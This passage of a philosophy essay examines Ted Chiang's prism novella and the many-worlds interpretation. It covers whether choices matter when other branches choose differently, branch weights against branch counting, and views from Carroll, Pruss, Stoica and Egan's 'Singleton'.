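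Most of the unhappiness in the support group differs from Kierkegaard's anxiety, which concerns choices that still lie ahead, because people mainly learn about past choices from a prism. White connects the two by noting that prisms give the question "What if?" a real answer. Someone who has learned how much depended on one decision has good reason to be nervous about the next.

### Does the prism change people?

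Hughes and Eisikovits extend their reading of Morrow's fraud to people in general, arguing that the prism lets people act on the character they already have and does not give them a new one. They find the same idea in Chiang's "The Truth of Fact, the Truth of Feeling", in which people can replay video of any moment in their past. Couples who like to settle scores use the recordings to do so, and people who want to improve themselves use them for that.

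Society at large is harder to fit into this view, because many people behave worse than they would have in a world without prisms. In the passage that Axvig reproduces, many become convinced that prisms cancel the moral weight of their actions. Few commit murder or other felonies, since they would still face the consequences in their own branch, but social scientists can easily detect a change in behaviour. Chiang borrows Edgar Allan Poe's phrase "the imp of the perverse" for the temptation to do wrong simply because one can, which many people now find harder to resist. White notes that Chiang later mentions a statistically significant rise in crimes of passion.

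Hughes and Eisikovits could reply that the temptation was there all along and that prisms only weakened a restraint. Crimes of passion fit this reply because, as noted on Very Bad Wizards, they could easily go either way. Glenn Oehlsen starts to leave SelfTalk, then changes his mind and shoots Morrow, but in the other Morrow's branch he does not shoot. However, if every new kind of behaviour counts as expressing an old tendency, no rise in crime could count against their view.

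Describing character in probabilities, as with Jorge, is more informative. Suppose a mistaken belief about prisms raises a man's chance of turning violent in a quarrel from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. He was already capable of violence, but a population of such men will have twice as many violent quarrels. Hughes and Eisikovits are right about Morrow, who needed no encouragement, but they underestimate the effect on people who did need it. If bad acts become habits, as Jorge's might have, some of those people's characters will change too.

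## Do choices matter if they are also made differently elsewhere?

A good choice still does good when another version of the same person chooses badly, because neither act undoes the other and the two branches rarely have equal weight. The good and the harm do cancel out in one narrow case, when someone uses a quantum measurement with even odds to choose between a good act and an equally harmful one. A deeper worry is that the laws of physics fix the weights of all the branches in advance, but that worry is about determinism and would arise even if there were only one world.

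### The offsetting argument

In the passage of the novella that Axvig reproduces, many people fear that their choices are meaningless because a branch with the opposite choice counterbalances each one, although experts assure them that their choices mean as much as ever. The worry has three steps:

1. Whenever a person acts well, a paraself in another branch does the opposite.
2. The two acts cancel, so the total amount of good stays the same whatever the person does.
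3. Acting well therefore achieves nothing.

Before her sale to Scott, Nat worries about whether her choices matter if they are also made differently elsewhere. Another member of the support group gives her a logical reason to reject the argument that they don't, but she complains that this "doesn't explain why it's wrong". Axvig interprets her as asking why her paraselves would not simply act inconsistently with one another.

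Part of the explanation is that the second step needs a connection between the two acts. A commenter on the philosopher Alexander Pruss's blog describes a case with such a connection. Two strangers are drowning, you can save one and I can save the other, and each of us will act if the other does not. Your rescue then doesn't increase the number of people saved, because I would have saved someone if you hadn't. Branches aren't connected in this way, because linearity prevents anything Nat does from affecting a branch that has already split from hers. Her honesty therefore doesn't cause any paraself to cheat Lyle, and cheating him wouldn't cause any paraself to be honest.

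### Chiang's reply and Dana's

Chiang gives his own answer in his notes to the collection, which Axvig quotes. A person's choices over time reveal their character, he writes, and their choices across many worlds would reveal it in the same way. His example is Martin Luther. Anyone who could examine a multitude of Luthers would have to "go far afield" to find one who did not defy the church. (By the story's own logic, they would have to stick to branches that split after Luther's conception, since the others contain no Luther.)

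Dana's answer to Nat is that each decision shapes the character of the person who makes it. In the lines White quotes, Dana says that becoming a better person fills more and more of the later branches with "better versions of you".

Branch weights make both answers easier to test. Suppose a woman can either give a poor neighbour $100 or cheat him out of $100.

| How she decides | Weight of branches where she gives | Weight of branches where she cheats | Average effect on the neighbour |
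|---|---|---|---|
| A 90% tendency to help | 0.9 | 0.1 | +$80 |
| A 60% tendency to help | 0.6 | 0.4 | +$20 |
| She obeys the prism's light | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 |

All three women have paraselves who cheat, but only the third does no good on average. Even she would do some good if her paraself merely kept the money instead of cheating, because the neighbour would be $100 better off in branches with half of the weight and no worse off in the rest. The two acts cancel exactly only when the weights are equal and the bad act is as harmful as the good one is helpful. The third woman also can't blame the cheating on her paraself, because she made the plan before the split and knew that one of her two successors would cheat.

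The table supports Chiang. Dana's answer needs more care, because a paraself who chooses badly has successors as well, and they may get worse. Say that a good choice raises a person's tendency to help by ten percentage points and a bad one lowers it by ten. Someone who starts at 50% will have successors at 60% and 40%, in equal weights, so the average stays at 50%. Someone who starts at 80% does better:

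0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

Habit therefore improves the whole set of successors only if the person was already more likely than not to choose well. But Nat's decision affects only the branches that grow out of her own, and Dana is right about those however likely Nat was to choose well at the start.

### Does a decision split the world?

The table simplifies by treating a 90% tendency as a branch weight of 0.9, because a decision does not itself create branches. A woman with a 90% tendency to help may already be in a generous mood when her neighbour knocks. If so, she helps in almost all the branches that split off during their conversation, and most of the paraselves who refuse come from earlier splits.

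The programmer Hal Finney, who doubted Plaga's signalling scheme, suspects that the chemistry of nerve cells amplifies quantum variations enough to split a real brain even without outside disturbance. But he does not think the splitting is essential to how a brain works (Finney, 2002, *Morality and Many Worlds*).

Even if decisions do split, the branches need not include every option. Stoica (2024), in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea:

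a (Alice wants coffee, drinks coffee) + b (Alice wants tea, drinks tea)

If Alice wants coffee and has no wish for tea, b is zero and no branch contains an Alice drinking tea. Likewise, if someone has no inclination to cheat, no branch would contain that person cheating. An amplitude of exactly zero is probably an idealisation, since a stray disturbance could presumably tip even a firm preference very rarely, but a branch with so little weight would barely offset the choice made in the others.

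### Why weights count and numbers don't

Someone might object that every branch counts equally, however little weight it has, so a world with one helpful Nat and one dishonest Nat is evenly balanced. The online essay *Ethics in Many Worlds* gives an example in which counting branches this way leads to absurd advice. A person can book a five-hour spa session today or a two-hour session in ten days, and has to work on the other day. Suppose every world splits into ten each day, so one world today becomes 10¹⁰, or ten billion, by the tenth day.

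| | Five hours today | Two hours in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Counting branches | 1 × 5 = 5 hours | 10¹⁰ × 2 = 20 billion hours |
| Using branch weights | 1 × 5 = 5 hours | 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 2 = 2 hours |

If we count branches, the shorter session is billions of times better. The essay gives a similar example in which branches multiply tenfold a day. A half-hour dental procedure in ten days would then produce five billion hours of discomfort, so the patient should prefer a procedure today even if it takes all day. Actual branching is much faster, which makes the advice more extreme. The stakes would be so large that even someone who thought many worlds unlikely would have to follow the advice. The essay takes this possibility seriously, but also reports a philosopher of physics's warning that the result probably depends on counting branches and disappears if their total weight stays constant.

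There is good reason to think that it does disappear, because branches have no definite number. Decoherence is gradual, and the number of branches it produces depends on how finely one describes them. The philosopher David Wallace, quoted in the 2024 essay *Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse*, says there is "no non-arbitrary way" of counting. The combined weight of all the branches in which tomorrow is sunny can still be 0.7, however finely one divides them. Under the "branching indifference" axiom in Wallace's version of decision theory, extra branches are irrelevant unless they differ in something the person cares about. Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, compared three models and concluded that rational behaviour is possible only if branching is imprecise, though he warns readers not to assume that he still endorses this unpublished paper.

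Counting branches also gives wrong predictions. If a measurement has two outcomes and "up" has a branch weight of 0.9, someone who counted one branch for each outcome would expect "up" half the time. In the laboratory, "up" occurs about nine times in ten.

The essay's author has a stronger reply, which is that people in a low-weight branch feel pain as keenly as anyone else, so their pain should not matter less. One commenter answers that weight is a generalised way of counting experiences, not a measure of how each one feels. A headache hurts just as much if only one person has it, but a policy that gives one person a headache is still better than one that gives a thousand people headaches. Another commenter rightly objects that physics cannot force anybody to care about weights, but someone who refuses to use them has no definite number of people to use instead.

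### Carroll's case for ordinary ethics

In *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*, a Literary Hub excerpt from his book *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that many worlds leaves ethics almost unchanged. Some moral theories judge acts by rules, such as a duty not to lie, and the existence of other branches does not affect those rules. Utilitarians appear to have more of a problem, because they want to maximise total well-being. Carroll imagines a machine called QUMaD that repeatedly measures the spin of electrons. If each measurement doubled the number of worlds, it would also double total well-being, and whoever switched the machine on would be the most moral person who ever lived, although nobody's life would be any different. If each branch's well-being is instead multiplied by a weight of ½, a universe whose well-being is U becomes two branches worth ½U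 + ½U = U, so the machine does not increase the total.

Carroll also explains why a person should not treat a paraself's gains as her own. A philanthropist offers a physicist a million dollars if an electron turns out to be spin-up, in return for one dollar if it is spin-down. Before the measurement she should accept, since the deal is worth $499,999.50 on average. If the offer comes after she has seen "down", her counterpart's million gives her no reason to hand over a dollar, because the measurement has split one person into two. By the same reasoning, this Nat does not have to make up for the other Nat's dishonesty, and it does not excuse her either.

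Carroll allows an exception for a moral code based only on equality. An experiment might lead to something either wonderful or mildly pleasant for everyone. In a single world, people remain equal either way, but in many worlds, the people in one branch fare much better than the people in the other. Carroll doubts that inequality between people who can never meet should trouble anyone.

Supporters of many worlds disagree more sharply about gambles with one's own life. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, the physicist Max Tegmark believes that a person should always expect to survive a quantum device that kills its user on one of two results, because she can only find herself in a branch where she is alive. Carroll, Wallace and the philosopher David Papineau reject this. Carroll argues that people care now about the futures they stand to lose, and can care about all of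 their future selves in the same way.

Many worlds may also change how people think about risks to others. In Finney's example, a man speeds down a residential street and is relieved to have hit no one. Finney says the man still did actual harm, because he reduced the weight of the branches in which the local children survive. If the chance of killing a child was one in 10,000, a child died in branches with a weight of 0.0001. The philosopher David Pearce concludes that drivers should be "ultracautious". Vinding argues in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications* that this does not follow, because excessive caution has its own drawbacks and a one-in-10,000 risk was just as worth avoiding in a single world. The driver may still feel less relieved, since he can no longer tell himself that nothing happened.

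*Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* similarly distinguishes decisions from feelings. It accepts that decisions should stay the same but suggests that someone with cancer might take comfort from the branches in which she is well. But a healthy person who took this consolation seriously would also have to grieve for the branches in which she is ill.

### Are the weights already settled?

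Pruss thinks many worlds undermines morality much more than Carroll allows. He argues that reality as a whole stays the same whatever people do, so nobody ever relieves any suffering, and preventing an evil only changes which branch one ends up in. At most this leaves duties about a person's own conduct, and Pruss doubts that these survive either. If a person goes into every outgoing branch, she will act both well and badly whatever she chooses. If branching replaces her with new people, one of them will insult a sufferer and another will offer comfort, but she will do neither. If infinitely many minds share her body and hers follows just one branch, it is unclear whether she can control which.

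Pruss's argument about consequences works for the woman who obeys the light. Once she has committed herself, the total is the same whether she sees red or blue. But the total would have been different if she had decided for herself and had a 90% tendency to help. Pruss could reply that the laws of physics and the earlier state of the universe had already settled how she would decide. But that is determinism, which threatens the significance of choices just as much in a universe with a single history.

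The argument about duties has more to do with branching itself. Qureshi-Hurst raises a similar concern in *Many worlds, many selves*, because we can hold someone responsible for an act only if she is the same person who did it. If Alice splits into two different people, Lefty and Righty, she cannot be identical to both. Some philosophers conclude that she no longer exists. But splitting happens all the time, so on this view nobody could owe an apology for what they did yesterday. It seems better to relax the requirement that the person be identical. As Carroll notes, a person has many futures but only one past, and Lefty can trace a promise back to Alice without any doubt about who made it. Qureshi-Hurst is exploring the idea that a person is the story she tells about herself, which a split would not end.

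The physicist Nicolas Gisin objects on behalf of free will and creativity, for which he thinks many worlds leaves no room. Gisin (2022), in *The Multiverse Pandemic*, compares the spread of the interpretation to a disease. Stoica replies to three charges:

- **Many worlds is deterministic.** Stoica answers that a random event in the brain would not make a person freer than a coin toss would. Compatibilists, who think free will and determinism can both be true, say that people are free when their own motives and history produce their decisions.
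- **Every choice happens.** Alice's coffee shows that this is false. If she does want both drinks, Stoica thinks that having each in a different branch makes her more free.
- **Everything is entangled, which means that its quantum state is tied up with the state of everything else.** Within any one branch there is no more entanglement than in standard quantum mechanics, so an artist there can be as creative as in a single world.

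Stoica's first and third answers are persuasive, and so is the first half of his second. The idea that Alice gains freedom by having both drinks would not help Nat, who doesn't want to be both honest and dishonest. Stoica also speculates that present choices might fill in previously undetermined details of the early universe. This would allow a stronger kind of free will, but the case against the offsetting argument doesn't depend on it.

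Few people writing about decisions and ethics have cited Chiang's novella. It came up in a 2019 online discussion about whether altruism makes sense if everything that can happen does happen somewhere. One participant answered that someone who prefers the right-hand door to the left will probably go through it in most branches, and recommended the story. The questioner replied that even if some choices are likelier than others, it might be impossible to alter the whole distribution of branches from the inside, which would leave no room to change the course of things. This is Pruss's objection again, and the questioner agreed elsewhere in the discussion that it might really be a question about determinism. The others who connect the story to this subject are mainly interpreters of the story itself, such as White, Axvig and the hosts of Very Bad Wizards.

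Vinding also argues that even if ethics does require more than one possible future, people have reason to keep trying, because nobody can be certain that there is only one. If several futures are possible, a person has good reason to aim for the best of them, and if only one is possible, trying cannot lead to a worse one. This may persuade someone to act, but it would not reassure Nat that her choice makes a difference.

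### A mind that does not split

Greg Egan's story "Singleton" (2002) takes much more seriously than Chiang does the worry that our choices are offset by different ones elsewhere. A student named Ben comes across two men beating a kitchen worker in an alley. He starts to walk away, then turns back and intervenes, and the worker survives. Years later, Ben becomes convinced that other versions of him left the worker to die, and he comes to see his own happiness as won at their expense.

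Ben's solution is the Qusp, a quantum computer that can run a mind. Shielding isolates it from its surroundings during each step of a calculation, so that it interacts with the world only after reaching a definite result. Ben tests it on a simulated mouse in a maze, and the mouse takes the same route in all 10,000 identical trials. When he removes the shielding, the mouse's routes vary. He then wants to raise an artificial child whose mind runs on a Qusp, so that she will never make the same decision both ways.

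In *Quarantine essay*, an online exchange with readers, Egan (2008) explains that even with the device, the child would split into versions who saw every possible result if she threw a pair of dice. But if she chose a number between 1 and 12 herself, she would choose the same one in every branch from that moment.

Finney doubts that this would comfort Ben. An ordinary computer already gives the same output every time it gets the same input, so a mind running on one would not need a Qusp. More importantly, the child would still split whenever her surroundings did, and small differences in what she saw could lead her to decide differently. A Qusp also would not ensure that she chose well. If she were inclined to leave the man in the alley, every version of her facing exactly that situation would leave him.

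Finney complains that Egan mostly ignores branch weight, but Ben comes close to the idea when guilt makes him consider giving up on the Qusp. He realises that the more determined he is to build it, the more branches will contain one, and that weakening his resolve would only make things worse for his future selves. Dana gives Nat nearly the same advice in Chiang's story, published 17 years later.

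### Splitting on purpose

Some people want more splitting. Carroll describes a phone app called Universe Splitter, which sends a request to a laboratory in Switzerland, where a photon meets a half-silvered mirror and goes one way or the other. Someone who can't choose between two pizza toppings can let the result decide and have each in a different branch, though the two versions can't communicate without a prism. Qureshi-Hurst turned down a job offer and likes to think that another version of her accepted it.

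People concerned about human extinction have discussed using quantum measurements to make major decisions. Suppose one of two policies carries a 98% risk of catastrophe and the other carries none, but nobody knows which is which. If a government chooses by tossing an ordinary coin, every branch may get the dangerous policy. If it uses a 50/50 quantum measurement, half of the branch weight is certain to get the safe one. The overall risk is 49% either way, so the measurement helps only if humanity's survival in at least some branches matters in itself, beyond the total weight of the branches where it survives.

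Even then the benefit is doubtful. Branches already diverge on their own, so much that different people are born in them. One critic thought it astronomically unlikely that a deliberate split would decide whether any branch survived, and the idea's proposer became less enthusiastic about it. Randomising is also worse than choosing whenever people know which option is better. A 50/50 quantum choice between a policy with a 1% risk of extinction and one with a 3% risk gives extinction a total weight of 2%, twice that of choosing the safer policy.
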